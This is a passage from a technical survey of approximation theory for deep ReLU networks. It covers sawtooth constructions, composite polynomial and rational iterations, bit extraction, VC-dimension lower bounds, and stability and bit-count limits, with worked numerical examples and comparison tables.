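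$$f_m(x)=x-\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{h_s(x)}{4^s}.$$

At $x=\tfrac12$, for instance, only $h_1$ is nonzero, and the formula gives $\tfrac12-\tfrac14=\tfrac14$.

A network can compute the sawtooths in sequence and subtract each one as it goes. Two neurons per layer produce the next sawtooth, and a third carries the running value $f_{s-1}(x)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it is never negative. The network has width 3 and $12m-2$ parameters. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a depth of at most $\lceil\tfrac12\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil+1$.

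| Compositions $m$ | Largest error | Network parameters | Pieces of an interpolating linear spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.0156 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.00391 | 34 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.000977 | 46 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.000244 | 58 | 32 |
| 6 | 0.0000610 | 70 | 64 |

No interpolating linear spline can match this error with fewer pieces, since the longest of $n$ pieces has length at least $1/n$. The best knots are evenly spaced, so the spline stores only $2^m+1$ heights. Up to $m=6$ the spline is smaller than the network, with 65 heights against 70 parameters at $m=6$. At $m=7$ the network is smaller, with 82 parameters against 129 heights. At $m=10$, where the error is $2.4\times10^{-7}$, the network has 118 parameters and the spline has 1,025 heights.

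### From squares to analytic functions

Squares give products through the identity

$$xy=\tfrac12\bigl((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\bigr).$$

The squaring network works on $[0,1]$, so for $|x|,|y|\le M$ the three inputs are $|x+y|/(2M)$, $|x|/(2M)$ and $|y|/(2M)$, and the result is multiplied by $2M^2$ instead of $\tfrac12$. Two ReLUs compute each absolute value, since $|t|=\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)$. If each square has error at most $\delta$, the product has error at most $6M^2\delta$. With $M=1$, eleven compositions per square keep the error below $10^{-6}$. The output is also exactly zero whenever one factor is zero, so multiplying by a localised bump gives a localised function.

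A network can compute powers by repeated multiplication, since $x^{j+1}=x\cdot x^j$. On $[0,1]$, multiplying by $x$ does not increase the error in $x^j$, so each step adds only its own error of $\delta$. A polynomial of degree $n$ needs $n-1$ such products, and a network of fixed width can compute them in sequence while carrying $x$ and the partial sum forward.

Suppose now that $f(x)=\sum a_jx^j$ with $|a_j|\le C\rho^{-j}$ for some $\rho>1$, so that $f$ is analytic in a disc larger than the unit disc. Cutting the series off after degree $n$ leaves an error of order $\rho^{-n}$. For the products to be equally accurate, each needs a number of layers proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$, and so to $n$. There are about $n$ products, so the network has $N\approx n^2$ parameters up to a constant, and its error is of order

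$$e^{-c\sqrt N}.$$

This rate is slower than that of the polynomial itself, whose error falls like $e^{-cN}$ in its number of coefficients. It improves on linear splines, whose error falls only like $N^{-2}$ on any curved target. A deep ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but it can have exponentially many pieces.

### Iterations older than networks

Composition multiplies detail for smooth maps as well. The quadratic $q(x)=2x^2-1$ sends $\cos\theta$ to $\cos2\theta$, by the double-angle formula $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$. Applying it $k$ times gives $\cos(2^k\theta)$, a polynomial of degree $2^k$ in $x=\cos\theta$ that runs between $-1$ and $1$ on each of $2^k$ intervals. The logistic map $4x(1-x)$ is the same quadratic after a change of variable. According to *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem*, a paper from 2000 used the logistic map to study sigmoidal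 networks.

Numerical analysts have long used composition to compute roots. Newton's method for $\sqrt x$ starts at $f_0(x)=1$ and repeats

$$f_{k+1}(x)=\frac12\left(f_k(x)+\frac{x}{f_k(x)}\right).$$

At $x=\tfrac12$ the iteration gives 0.75, then 0.70833, then 0.707108, which is within about $10^{-6}$ of $\sqrt{1/2}$. Each $f_k$ is a ratio of two polynomials whose degrees roughly double at every step, although the rule stays the same. The method is much slower near zero, because $f_k(0)=2^{-k}$. Reducing the error at $x=0$ to $2\times10^{-6}$ takes 19 steps.

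Gawlik and Nakatsukasa (2019), in *Approximating the pth root by composite rational functions*, remove this bottleneck by rescaling each step. For the square root their iteration is

$$f_{k+1}=\frac12\left(\sqrt{\alpha_k}\,f_k+\frac{x}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}\,f_k}\right),\qquad\alpha_{k+1}=\frac{2\sqrt{\alpha_k}}{1+\alpha_k}.$$

The starting value $\alpha_0=\alpha$ tunes the iteration to the interval $[\alpha^2,1]$. After a final rescaling, the error on all of $[0,1]$ is at most the larger of $2\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha_k)/(1+\alpha_k)$. For $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the next five values of $\alpha_k$ are about 0.002, 0.089, 0.549, 0.957 and 0.99975, and the sixth is within $10^{-8}$ of 1. Six steps therefore reduce the error bound to $2\times10^{-6}$.

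For $p$-th roots in general, they prove that $k$ steps, with a number of parameters of order $pk$, give a rational function of degree $n\approx p^k$ with error at most $\exp(-bn^c)$. The exponent $c$ is $\tfrac12$ for square roots, as it is for the best rational functions, and about 0.23 for cube roots. So when $p\ge3$, these composites are less accurate than the best rational functions of the same degree. But their degree grows exponentially with the number $d$ of parameters, so the error decreases doubly exponentially in $d$, as $\exp(-c_1e^{c_2d})$. By comparison, approximations to $x^\alpha$ on graded meshes reduce the error only to $e^{-c\sqrt n}$ with $n$ coefficients.

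Building on papers by Rutishauser (1963) and Ninomiya (1970), Nakatsukasa and Freund proved that suitable compositions of the sign function's best rational approximants are again best approximants, of higher degree, so composition loses no accuracy for a given degree. Gawlik and Nakatsukasa report that two layers of degree 17, with about 68 parameters, bring the error below $10^{-15}$ away from the jump.

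### Deep polynomials

These iterations use division. Yeon (2025), in *Deep Univariate Polynomial and Conformal Approximation*, studies compositions that only add and multiply. A chain of polynomials with degrees $d_1,\dots,d_L$ has degree $d_1d_2\cdots d_L$. Yeon and Damelin (2025), in *Uniform Approximation of Functions with Asymmetric Growth and Decay*, count its free parameters. The layers have $\sum(d_\ell+1)$ coefficients in total. At each of the $L-1$ joins, the next layer can undo any shift and rescaling of the previous one, so two coefficients are redundant. This leaves

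$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(d_\ell+1)-2(L-1)=d_1+\dots+d_L-L+2.$$

Two quintics give a polynomial of degree 25 with 10 free parameters, where a general polynomial of that degree has 26.

Bensalah, Nouy and Soffo (2025), in *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks*, give an example in which reusing an intermediate result simplifies a complicated formula. Their polynomial is

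$$625t^{10}-1500t^8+1200t^6-340t^4+16t^2.$$

With $g(u)=5u^3-4u$, it is simply $t\,g(g(t))$.

The function $|x|$, on which a single polynomial of degree $n$ has error of order $1/n$, shows what composition gains and wastes. Yeon uses the iteration

$$f_{k+1}=\tfrac12f_k(3-x^2f_k^2),\qquad f_0=1.$$

For $x\ne0$, $f_k$ converges to $1/|x|$, so $x^2f_k$ converges to $|x|$. Near zero each step multiplies $f_k$ by only about $\tfrac32$, and the largest error over $[-1,1]$ shrinks by a factor of about $\tfrac23$ per step. After ten steps the composite has degree 59,050 and an error of about 0.005, which a single polynomial can reach at a degree of about 60. After twenty steps the error is about 0.00008, and a single polynomial would need a degree of roughly 3,500 to match it, while the composite repeats one short formula twenty times.

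Yeon also fitted deep polynomials to other functions by least squares on $[-1,1]$, starting from random coefficients, and compared them with single polynomials with the same number of free coefficients. The clearest gain was on $\tanh(50x)$, which climbs steeply through zero. With 28 free coefficients each, two composed layers of degree 14 reached an $L^2$ error of 0.00165, and the single polynomial reached 0.133. Bernstein's inequality explains the gap, since a polynomial of degree 27 that stays between $-1$ and 1 on this interval cannot have a slope of 50 at zero, whereas the composite has degree 196, which is high enough to allow that slope. The single polynomial minimised the maximum error rather than the $L^2$ error, so the comparison slightly favours the composite.

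The result for the gentler $\tanh(3x)$ is less clear. Yeon reports accuracies of $10^{-4}$ for two cubics and $10^{-3}$ for a single polynomial with six coefficients, but the cubics printed in the paper have an $L^2$ error of 0.024.

Finding good coefficients was difficult. When two quartics were composed to approximate Runge's function $1/(1+25x^2)$, three of ten random starts reached an error of 0.0273, while the others ended between 0.0295 and 0.0964. On a Bessel function, an oscillating function from wave physics, one search stopped at an error of 0.27. A method that steers away from minima already found then reduced the error to 0.017. For a harder Bessel function, the best two of 10,000 runs had errors of $3.42\times10^{-5}$ and $3.46\times10^{-5}$, but their inner polynomials differed by up to 0.4 and their outer ones by up to 0.3, so very different layers can compose to almost the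 same function.

Yeon and Damelin find that training all layers together becomes increasingly ill-conditioned as the composite degree rises. They instead fix the inner layers as increasing polynomials that map an interval to itself, and fit only the outer polynomial and a decaying weight. The outer fit is then a linear program, which reliable algorithms can solve. On an option-pricing function, this method had a uniform error of order $10^{-3}$, compared with $10^{-1}$ for a sum of cosines with the same budget.

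### Functions that repeat at every scale

Smoothness plays no part in the tent-map construction. If the weights $4^{-s}$ in the formula for the parabola become $2^{-s}$, the sawtooths add up to the Takagi function

$$T(x)=\sum_{s\ge1}\frac{h_s(x)}{2^s},$$

which is continuous but has no derivative anywhere. Daubechies and colleagues point out that $m$ terms still leave an error of at most $2^{-m}$, so a network whose size is proportional to $m$ is exponentially accurate. The reason is that $T$ contains copies of itself:

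$$T(x)=\tfrac12h(x)+\tfrac12T(h(x)).$$

Many functions in wavelet theory and computer-aided design have a similar property. A function $\varphi$ is refinable if it is a sum of half-width copies of itself,

$$\varphi(x)=\sum_{j=0}^{N}c_j\,\varphi(2x-j).$$

The coefficients $c_j$ form its mask. To compute $\varphi$, one starts from a simple piecewise linear function $g$ on $[0,N]$ and repeatedly applies the operator

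$$(Vg)(x)=\sum_{j=0}^{N}c_j\,g(2x-j).$$

If $g$ has its breakpoints at the integers, then $V^ng$ can have $N2^n$ pieces. Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues proved in *Neural Network Approximation of Refinable Functions* (2021) that a ReLU network with fixed width, and depth proportional to $n$, produces $V^ng$ exactly. Under standard conditions on the mask, $V^ng$ converges to $\varphi$ geometrically, so the network approximates $\varphi$ with error at most a constant times $\lambda^n$ for some $\lambda<1$.

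The proof cuts the graph of $g$ into $N$ unit-length parts and stacks them into a vector $G(x)$ with $x\in[0,1]$. One application of $V$ then multiplies this vector by one of two fixed matrices, $T_0$ or $T_1$, depending on whether $x$ lies in the left or the right half of the interval. After $n$ applications the vector is

$$T_{B_1(x)}T_{B_2(x)}\cdots T_{B_n(x)}\,G(R^n(x)),$$

where $B_1(x),B_2(x),\dots$ are the binary digits of $x$ and $R^n(x)$ is what remains after removing the first $n$ digits and rescaling. The best-known continuous wavelet of Ingrid Daubechies has a mask of four numbers. Ten steps can produce 3,072 pieces, all from products of two $3\times3$ matrices filled with those four numbers and zeros.

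A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot exactly compute binary digits, which jump between 0 and 1. The 2021 proof therefore splits $g$ into bumps that vanish near the jumps, where a continuous substitute for the digits is wrong. *Neural network realization of binary refinement iterates via a two-chart atlas selector* (Gantumur, 2026) gives a construction that does not need the functions to vanish there. *Exact ReLU realization of tensor-product refinement iterates* (2026) extends the exact result to two variables, again with bounded width and depth proportional to $n$. Its theorem covers the finite iterates but includes no separate error bound for their limit.

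### Copies are cheap, independent pieces are not

Every target so far has been a single function that a short rule can describe. The pieces of a sawtooth all have the same width and slopes that differ only in sign, and changing one weight in an early layer alters many of them. DeVore and colleagues stress that a small network therefore cannot produce most functions with exponentially many pieces. In 2020 they posed the open problem of determining which piecewise linear functions with breakpoints at multiples of $2^{-n}$ a deep network of given size can produce.

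Counting dimensions shows how restrictive this is. A continuous piecewise linear function on a grid of $2^k$ equal cells is determined by its heights at the $2^k+1$ grid points, which can be chosen independently. A network with $N$ parameters maps its parameters to a list of these heights, and the heights change at a bounded rate over any bounded set of parameters. If $N<2^k+1$, the lists the network can produce have zero volume in the space of all lists, just as a smooth curve has zero area in the plane. Almost every choice of heights therefore needs at least $2^k+1$ parameters. For $k=20$ this is more than a million, compared with 121 for the sawtooth.

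Allowing a small error changes this result little if the parameters have limited precision. Suppose every height is 0 or 1. There are $2^{2^k+1}$ such functions, and any two differ by 1 somewhere, so no single network can approximate two of them with error less than $\tfrac12$. Since $m$ bits can describe at most $2^m$ networks, approximating all these functions this closely takes at least $2^k+1$ bits. With encodable parameters, the network therefore needs about $2^k$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

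Deep networks can also represent independent pieces efficiently. Daubechies and colleagues proved that for any fixed width of at least four, a network with at most $Cn$ parameters can reproduce every linear spline with $n$ free breakpoints, once $n$ is large enough for that width. They also treat a case between full independence and full repetition, in which a pattern with $k$ breakpoints appears, stretched or shrunk, on $m$ separate intervals. A spline needs about $km$ breakpoints for this, but a network of fixed width needs only on the order of $k+m$ parameters. If a pattern with 100 breakpoints appears in 100 places, the spline needs about 10,000 breakpoints, while the network needs on the order of 200 parameters.

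Smoothness alone does not guarantee this kind of repetition. Yarotsky proved that for every dimension $d$ and every number $r$ of bounded derivatives, there is a function whose required network size does not grow more slowly than $\varepsilon^{-d/(9r)}$ as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For $x^2$, the required size grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

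## Faster rates on smooth functions and their cost in stability and bits

Very deep ReLU networks approximate functions in the standard smoothness classes with far fewer parameters than polynomials or finite elements need, even though most smooth functions contain no repeated pattern that composition could reproduce with few parameters. They do this by storing a great deal of information in each weight, so the size of the advantage depends on whether one counts the weights or the digits in them.

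### Twice the classical exponent

In 2018 Yarotsky, in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, studied networks of fixed width whose depth grows in proportion to the number of parameters $N$. For every continuous target $f$ on the $d$-dimensional cube, such a network achieves an error of at most

$$a\,\omega_f\bigl(c\,N^{-2/d}\bigr),$$

where $\omega_f(r)$ is the largest change in $f$ over a distance $r$, and $a$ and $c$ depend only on $d$. For a target with bounded slope this gives $N^{-2/d}$, twice the classical exponent. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the doubling to any number $s$ of bounded derivatives in 2020, and in 2022 Shen, Yang and Zhang worked out how the error depends on width and depth together for $s\le1$. Siegel (2024), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, then proved the rate

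$$N^{-2s/d}$$

for Sobolev and Besov classes in general. The derivatives may be measured in any $L_q$ and the error in any $L_p$ with $p,q\ge1$, as long as $1/q-1/p<s/d$. If the reverse strict inequality holds, the class contains functions outside $L_p$, and no network can approximate those at all.

In the ten-variable example with two derivatives and a target error of 0.01, the new exponent gives

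$$N^{-4/10}=0.01\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N=100^{2.5}=10^5,$$

where a fixed basis needs $10^{10}$ coefficients. Halving the error multiplies $N$ by about 5.7 instead of 32.

These figures ignore constants, which matter a lot here. Siegel's networks have width $25d+31$, which is 281 in ten dimensions. Each extra hidden layer then has 79,242 parameters, so $10^5$ parameters are enough for only two hidden layers. The construction that Mao and Xu quote from Shen, Yang and Zhang has width $d\,3^{d+3}$, or nearly 16 million in the same dimension. The theorem describes how fast the error falls as such a network gets deeper, so $10^5$ is not an estimate of the size of an actual network with error 0.01.

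### Packing digits into a weight

The doubled exponent comes from bit extraction, a technique that Peter Bartlett and colleagues introduced in 1998 for a different purpose. It is easiest to follow for a function $f$ on $[0,1]$ whose slope never exceeds 1.

We split the interval into $n$ coarse cells and each coarse cell into $n$ fine ones, giving $n^2$ fine cells of width $1/n^2$. We then round the value of $f$ at the left end of each fine cell down to a multiple of $1/n^2$. Since $f$ changes by at most $1/n^2$ between neighbouring fine cells, the rounded value goes down, stays level or goes up by one step. The resulting staircase is within $2/n^2$ of $f$. Its $n^2$ moves are nearly independent, and a spline would need on the order of $n^2$ parameters to store them.

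Now write 0 for down, 1 for level and 2 for up. The moves inside one coarse cell become a string of digits $b_1,b_2,\dots,b_n$, which fits into a single number:

$$\theta=\sum_{t=1}^{n}b_t\,4^{-t}.$$

For example, the moves up, level, up, down have the digits 2, 1, 2, 0 and give $\theta=0.59375$. Multiplying by 4 gives 2.375, whose whole part, 2, is the first digit. Multiplying the remainder, 0.375, by 4 gives 1.5, so the second digit is 1. Two more rounds give 2 and 0. Subtracting 1 from each digit and taking running sums recovers the heights above the start: 1, 1, 2 and 1.

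A network can do all of this for a given $x$ with order $n$ parameters. Its early layers find the coarse cell that contains $x$ and output the starting height and the number $\theta$ for that cell. Both are step functions of $x$ with $n$ levels, so a deep network of fixed width can produce them with order $n$ parameters. Another step function gives the position $k$ of the fine cell within the coarse one. The network then applies $n$ identical blocks of a few layers each. Each block extracts one digit, adds the corresponding move to a running sum if the digit is among the first $k$, and passes the remainder to the next block. Because all $n$ coarse cells share these blocks, $n$ stored numbers and $n$ blocks are enough to reproduce $n^2$ moves. The network's error is of order $n^{-2}$, whereas a linear spline's is of order $n^{-1}$.

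A ReLU network is continuous and cannot compute whole parts exactly, which explains the choice of base 4 for three digits. Since the digit 3 never occurs, the remainder after any digit is at most $\tfrac24+\tfrac2{16}+\dots=\tfrac23$. The number $u=4\theta$ therefore always lies in $[0,\tfrac23]$, $[1,\tfrac53]$ or $[2,\tfrac83]$, and a continuous function can climb from one whole number to the next in the gaps:

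$$3\sigma(u-\tfrac23)-3\sigma(u-1)+3\sigma(u-\tfrac53)-3\sigma(u-2).$$

In base 3 the gaps would shrink to $3^{-n}$ and the slopes would grow to $3^n$, as they do in Yarotsky's 2018 proof. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, credits the spare digit to a 2024 paper by Ou and colleagues and extends the idea to larger digits, which keeps all the weights bounded.

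Continuity can also cause errors at the edges of the cells, where the lookup staircases should jump. The network can only ramp across a thin strip, and inside the strip it may look up a meaningless $\theta$. In $d$ dimensions, Nagler evaluates the network at $2d+1$ closely spaced points along a diagonal and takes the median of the outputs. For each coordinate, at most one of these points lies in a strip, so at most $d$ outputs can be wrong and the median lies between two good ones. Several earlier proofs smoothed one coordinate at a time, tripling the width each time. In ten dimensions that takes 59,049 copies of the network, compared with 21 for the diagonal.

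Higher smoothness needs one more idea. Suppose $f$ has two derivatives and the fine grid has spacing $1/K$. The values on the grid must then be accurate to about $K^{-2}$, but neighbouring values can differ by about $K^{-1}$, which is many steps instead of one. Storing every value separately takes on the order of $\log K$ digits each, and earlier constructions lost logarithmic factors in this way. Nagler stores the differences of the differences. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 have first differences 1, 3, 5, 7 and second differences 2, 2, 2, and summing twice restores them. For any function with two bounded derivatives, the second differences on the grid are of order $K^{-2}$, so one bounded digit per value is enough. With $s$ derivatives, differences of order $\lceil s\rceil$ do the same for the coefficients of local Taylor polynomials. Nagler's theorem covers every $s>0$: networks of width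 of order $W\ge2$ and depth of order $L$, with all weights at most 1 in size, have a uniform error of order

$$(W^2L^2\log W)^{-s/d}$$

on functions with $s$ bounded derivatives (again with Hölder exponents for fractional $s$).

When a target's derivatives are large only on small regions, the network needs smaller cells there and has to store their locations. Siegel reduces this to storing a long list of integers that are mostly zero. If the list has $n$ entries and their absolute values add up to $M\le n$, recording the gaps between nonzero entries and their values takes about $M(1+\log_2(n/M))$ bits. A network of fixed width can store the list with depth proportional to the square root of the number of bits. For a million entries whose absolute values total 100, this is about 1,430 bits, whose square root is about 38. For functions on a square with two derivatives in $L_1$, the $L^2$ error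 falls as $N^{-2}$, compared with $n^{-1}$ for the best $n$ wavelets and no better than $n^{-1/2}$ for a fixed basis of $n$ functions.

### How far depth can raise the exponent

One family of test functions shows why the exponent cannot exceed $2s/d$. We divide the cube into $K^d$ cells and place a smooth bump of height $cK^{-s}$ in each, pointing up or down. If the constant $c$ is small enough, all $2^{K^d}$ choices of direction give functions with $s$ derivatives bounded by 1.

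A network that approximates one of these functions with an error below $cK^{-s}$ must have the right sign at the centre of every bump. If an architecture can do this for the whole class, then changing its weights produces every possible pattern of signs at $K^d$ points. The largest number of points for which an architecture can do this is its VC dimension $V$, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The worst-case error is therefore at least of order $V^{-s/d}$. In 2017 Bartlett and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with $N$ parameters and $L$ layers has

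$$V\le C\,N\,L\ln N.$$

With a fixed number of layers, the exponent therefore stays at $s/d$ up to logarithms. The number of layers cannot exceed $N$, so the exponent is at most $2s/d$ at any depth, even if every weight has infinitely many digits. This argument fails when the error is an average rather than a maximum, because the network can then get some signs wrong. Siegel found another argument that gives the same exponent in every $L_p$.

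Intermediate depths give intermediate exponents. For functions of bounded slope, Yarotsky proved that depth $N^\beta$ with $0<\beta\le1$ gives the rate $N^{-(1+\beta)/d}$, and that no much shallower network can match it. The networks for $\beta<1$ combine a wide, shallow part that looks up the stored numbers with a narrow, deep part that decodes them. Nagler's theorem gives the same tradeoff between depth and parameter count for all $s$. A network of width $W$ and depth $L$ has about $N=W^2L$ parameters, so its error is $(NL)^{-s/d}$ apart from the logarithm. The ten-variable example needs $NL=10^{10}$, which a network can reach with $10^7$ parameters at depth $10^3$ or with $10^5$ parameters at depth $10^5$. The deeper network must run its $10^5$ layers one after another.

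Nagler leaves one regime open for weights of unlimited size. If the width grows and the depth grows faster than every power of the width, the known upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension do not match, and larger weights might still improve the rate.

### Other activations and a family with three parameters

Other activations also achieve the doubled exponent. Siegel points out that a fixed-size network with another activation can often approximate a ReLU as closely as desired, and that this holds for every continuous piecewise polynomial activation that is not itself a polynomial. The VC bound also extends to piecewise polynomial activations.

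The number of parameters does not bound the VC dimension when the activation is periodic. The single parameter in $\sin(\theta x)$ can produce any pattern of signs at any finite number of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so the VC dimension is infinite. In 2022, Zhang, Shen and Yang used an activation with a periodic part to approximate every continuous function to any accuracy with a fixed number of neurons. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) studies fixed-size networks in the Sobolev setting.

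Mao and Xu reduce this kind of result to a family with three parameters:

$$g(x)=\theta_1\cos\bigl(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\bigr),$$

where $\lfloor t\rfloor$ is $t$ rounded down to a whole number. Every continuous function on $[0,1]$ is the uniform limit of functions of this form. To see why, set $\theta_3=K$, so that the rounding numbers the cells of width $1/K$ as $k=0,1,2,\dots$ The values $\cos 0,\cos1,\cos2,\dots$ are linearly independent over the rational numbers, which follows from the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem. A theorem of Leopold Kronecker then implies that, as $\theta_2$ runs through the real numbers, the angles $\theta_2\cos k$ come arbitrarily close to every combination of angles at once. Let $\theta_1$ be the largest value of $|f|$. For some $\theta_2$, the number $\theta_1\cos(\theta_2\cos k)$ is then close to $f$ on cell $k$ for all $k$ simultaneously.

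The error goes to zero while the parameter count stays at three, so this scheme's rate in the number of parameters is better than any power of $N$. But as with the single curve through a whole class, the parameters need more and more digits. To match arbitrary values on $K$ cells, $\theta_2$ needs a number of digits that grows at least in proportion to $K$. A meaningful comparison of schemes must rule this out, either by restricting how the parameters depend on the target or by counting their digits.

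### Continuous and stable choices of parameters

In 1989 DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proposed requiring the parameters to depend continuously on the target. A method then consists of a continuous map $a$ from targets to lists of $N$ parameters and a continuous map $M$ from parameters back to functions. The manifold width of a class is the smallest worst-case error over all such pairs. On the standard smoothness classes it is at least of order $N^{-s/d}$.

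The bumps from the VC argument give a short proof for the uniform norm. Let $K^d$ be slightly larger than $N$, and let the height of each bump vary freely between $-cK^{-s}$ and $cK^{-s}$, with at least one bump at full size. These functions form the surface of a cube, which is a deformed sphere of dimension $K^d-1\ge N$. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from such a sphere to lists of $N$ numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. Hence some $f$ and its negative $-f$ receive the same parameters and the same approximant. Since $f$ and $-f$ are $2cK^{-s}$ apart at the top of a full-size bump, the approximant differs from one of them by at least $cK^{-s}$, which is of order $N^{-s/d}$. The proof assumes nothing about the map $M$, so changing the architecture cannot avoid this bound.

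Bit extraction avoids this limit because its weights do not depend continuously on the target. As the target changes gradually, one of its rounded values eventually moves to the next step, which changes a digit and makes $\theta$ jump. Yarotsky shows that, for functions of bounded slope, every exponent above $1/d$ requires such jumps.

Jumps in the parameters are not harmful in themselves. They also occur in best $n$-term approximation, where a small change in the target can swap one term for another if their coefficients are almost equal. If a method approximates two targets $f_1$ and $f_2$ to within $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ by at most $\|f_1-f_2\|+2\varepsilon$, however far apart the parameters are. Numerical problems arise when a tiny change in a parameter causes a large change in the output. An error of $4^{-t}$ in $\theta$ alters the $t$-th digit and shifts the staircase from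 the $t$-th fine cell onwards. Standard double-precision numbers have 53 significant bits, enough for only 26 digits in base 4.

Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, therefore define a stable manifold width, which requires $a$ and $M$ to be not just continuous but Lipschitz, each with a constant of at most $\gamma$, independent of $n$. They prove that this width cannot fall at a faster power of $n$ than the metric entropy $\varepsilon_n(K)$ of the class, the smallest error that $n$ bits allow. In any Hilbert space, such as $L^2$, stable methods can also reach that rate, since $26n$ parameters and $\gamma=2$ are enough for an error of at most $3\varepsilon_n(K)$.

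The proof of the second result constructs its maps from $2^n$ functions, chosen so that every target lies within $\varepsilon_n$ of one of them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a linear map into $26n$ dimensions that never stretches the distances between these functions and shrinks them by at most a factor of two. Its inverse is defined only on the $2^n$ image points, but Kirszbraun's theorem extends it to the whole space without increasing its Lipschitz constant of 2. A similar extension turns the first map into one that assigns parameters to every target. If a target is within $\varepsilon_n$ of a chosen function, their parameters are also within $\varepsilon_n$ of each other. The function reconstructed from the target's parameters is therefore within $2\varepsilon_n$ of the chosen function and within $3\varepsilon_n$ of the target.

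For Sobolev functions with error in $L^2$, the best stable rate is therefore $n^{-s/d}$, which projection onto polynomials already achieves. On other classes, stable methods can still gain from adapting to the target. For the variation class of shallow networks, the metric entropy is smaller than the Kolmogorov width by a factor of order $n^{-1/2}$. By the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, some stable nonlinear method therefore has a smaller error on that class than any fixed basis, by the same factor. The method in their proof is impractical because it starts from a list of $2^n$ functions.

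### Counting bits

The limit from metric entropy does not assume continuity. Approximating every member of the bump family with an error below $cK^{-s}$ takes $K^d$ bits, by the same count as for piecewise linear functions with independent heights. The worst-case error with $B$ bits is therefore at least of order $B^{-s/d}$. This order is exact for Sobolev classes, by a theorem of Birman and Solomyak.

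Mao and Xu use this limit to compare methods by the number of bits they store. Rounding a parameter to $\tau$ bits changes it by an amount proportional to $2^{-\tau}$, and the effect on the output is at most this change times the Lipschitz constant of the map from parameters to functions. The necessary $\tau$ therefore grows like the logarithm of the Lipschitz constant. For polynomials, finite elements and shallow networks with bounded coefficients, that constant grows at most like a power of $N$, so about $\log N$ bits per parameter are enough. For a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers of width $W$ and weights of size at most $R\ge1$, Mao and Xu bound it, up to a constant factor, by

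$$(L+1)(W+1)^{L+1}R^{L+1}.$$

The deep construction allows weights as large as $2^{CL}$, so the logarithm of the bound is of order $L^2$, or $N^2$ at fixed width. Multiplying by $N$ weights gives $B\approx N^3$ bits, and the error $N^{-2s/d}$ becomes $B^{-2s/(3d)}$. By this estimate, the deep network needs more bits than polynomials do for the same error. In the ten-variable example, it needs $10^{15}$ bits, compared with $10^{10}$ times a logarithmic factor for a classical basis.

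Mao and Xu say that a better construction might improve their estimate, and Nagler's networks provide such a construction for uniform approximation of functions with bounded derivatives. Their weights are at most 1, so the logarithm of the Lipschitz bound grows only in proportion to $L$. At fixed width, about $N$ bits per weight are therefore enough, so $B\approx N^2$ and the error is $B^{-s/d}$. The deep network then matches the classical order exactly, without the logarithmic factor that simple rounding adds for a polynomial. In the example, its $10^5$ weights have about $10^5$ bits each, or $10^{10}$ bits (1.25 gigabytes) in total.

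| Scheme | Error with $N$ parameters | Bits per parameter | Error with $B$ bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | $N^{-s/d}$ | $\log N$ | $(B/\log B)^{-s/d}$ |
| Deep ReLU network, weights up to $2^{CL}$ | $N^{-2s/d}$ | $N^2$ | $B^{-2s/(3d)}$ |
| Deep ReLU network, weights at most 1 | $N^{-2s/d}$ | $N$ | $B^{-s/d}$ |
| Lower bound for every method | none | any | $B^{-s/d}$ |

Mao and Xu's main conclusion, that no method beats the classical order on these classes when size is measured in bits, therefore holds. Their weaker exponent for deep networks comes from the particular construction and is little evidence about depth itself. The weights are still not encodable, because $N$ encodable weights fit into $N$ bits up to logarithmic factors, and these need on the order of $N^2$ bits.

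Hardware usually fixes the number $b$ of bits per weight in advance. A network with $N$ weights then holds $Nb$ bits, and its error cannot fall faster than $(Nb)^{-s/d}$. For constant $b$ this is the classical exponent again. In the ten-variable example, going from 1 bit per weight to 53 lowers this limit by a factor of only $53^{0.2}\approx2.2$, even in the most favourable case. If $b$ may grow, extra precision helps a fixed-width network until $b$ reaches about $N$, beyond which the VC bound limits the error. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) analyses this for functions on $[0,1]$ by combining limits from memory, VC dimension and numerical precision. It finds a middle range of $b$ in which networks use their memory optimally, and shows how to trade depth for precision. Extra layers add parameters, so a network that replaces long weights with more short ones loses the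 doubled exponent.

The number of parameters also says little about how much data a network needs. Nagler considers $n$ noisy samples of a function with $s$ bounded derivatives and fits a network by least squares. With a suitable size, the expected squared error is of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)},$$

and Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can do better in the worst case. The rate is the same for every width and depth with the same value of $W^2L^2\log W$. A very deep network with few parameters therefore needs as many samples as a wide, shallow one with many. Weights that grow exponentially with depth would make the guarantee worse, because they enlarge the set of functions that the fit has to choose between.

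### Particular targets and whole classes

These limits concern the worst case over a class of functions, while an application usually involves one target or a few. The continuity argument does not apply to a single function, because the parameters have no varying target to depend on. For instance, the sawtooth network for $x^2$ has one fixed list of weights. These weights are short binary fractions, so the network's accuracy is still exponential when its size is measured in bits.

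Yarotsky gives a related defence of discontinuous weights. Many nonlinear methods choose their parameters discontinuously, and Kainen and colleagues showed in 1999 that optimal approximation by neural networks generally does too. Yarotsky also notes that the very deep construction resembles residual networks, since some of its channels only carry data forward, and expects the theorem to help explain those networks. The resemblance is limited to the wiring. The constructed weights are long strings of digits that encode a particular function, and the proof gives no evidence that image-recognition networks contain such weights.

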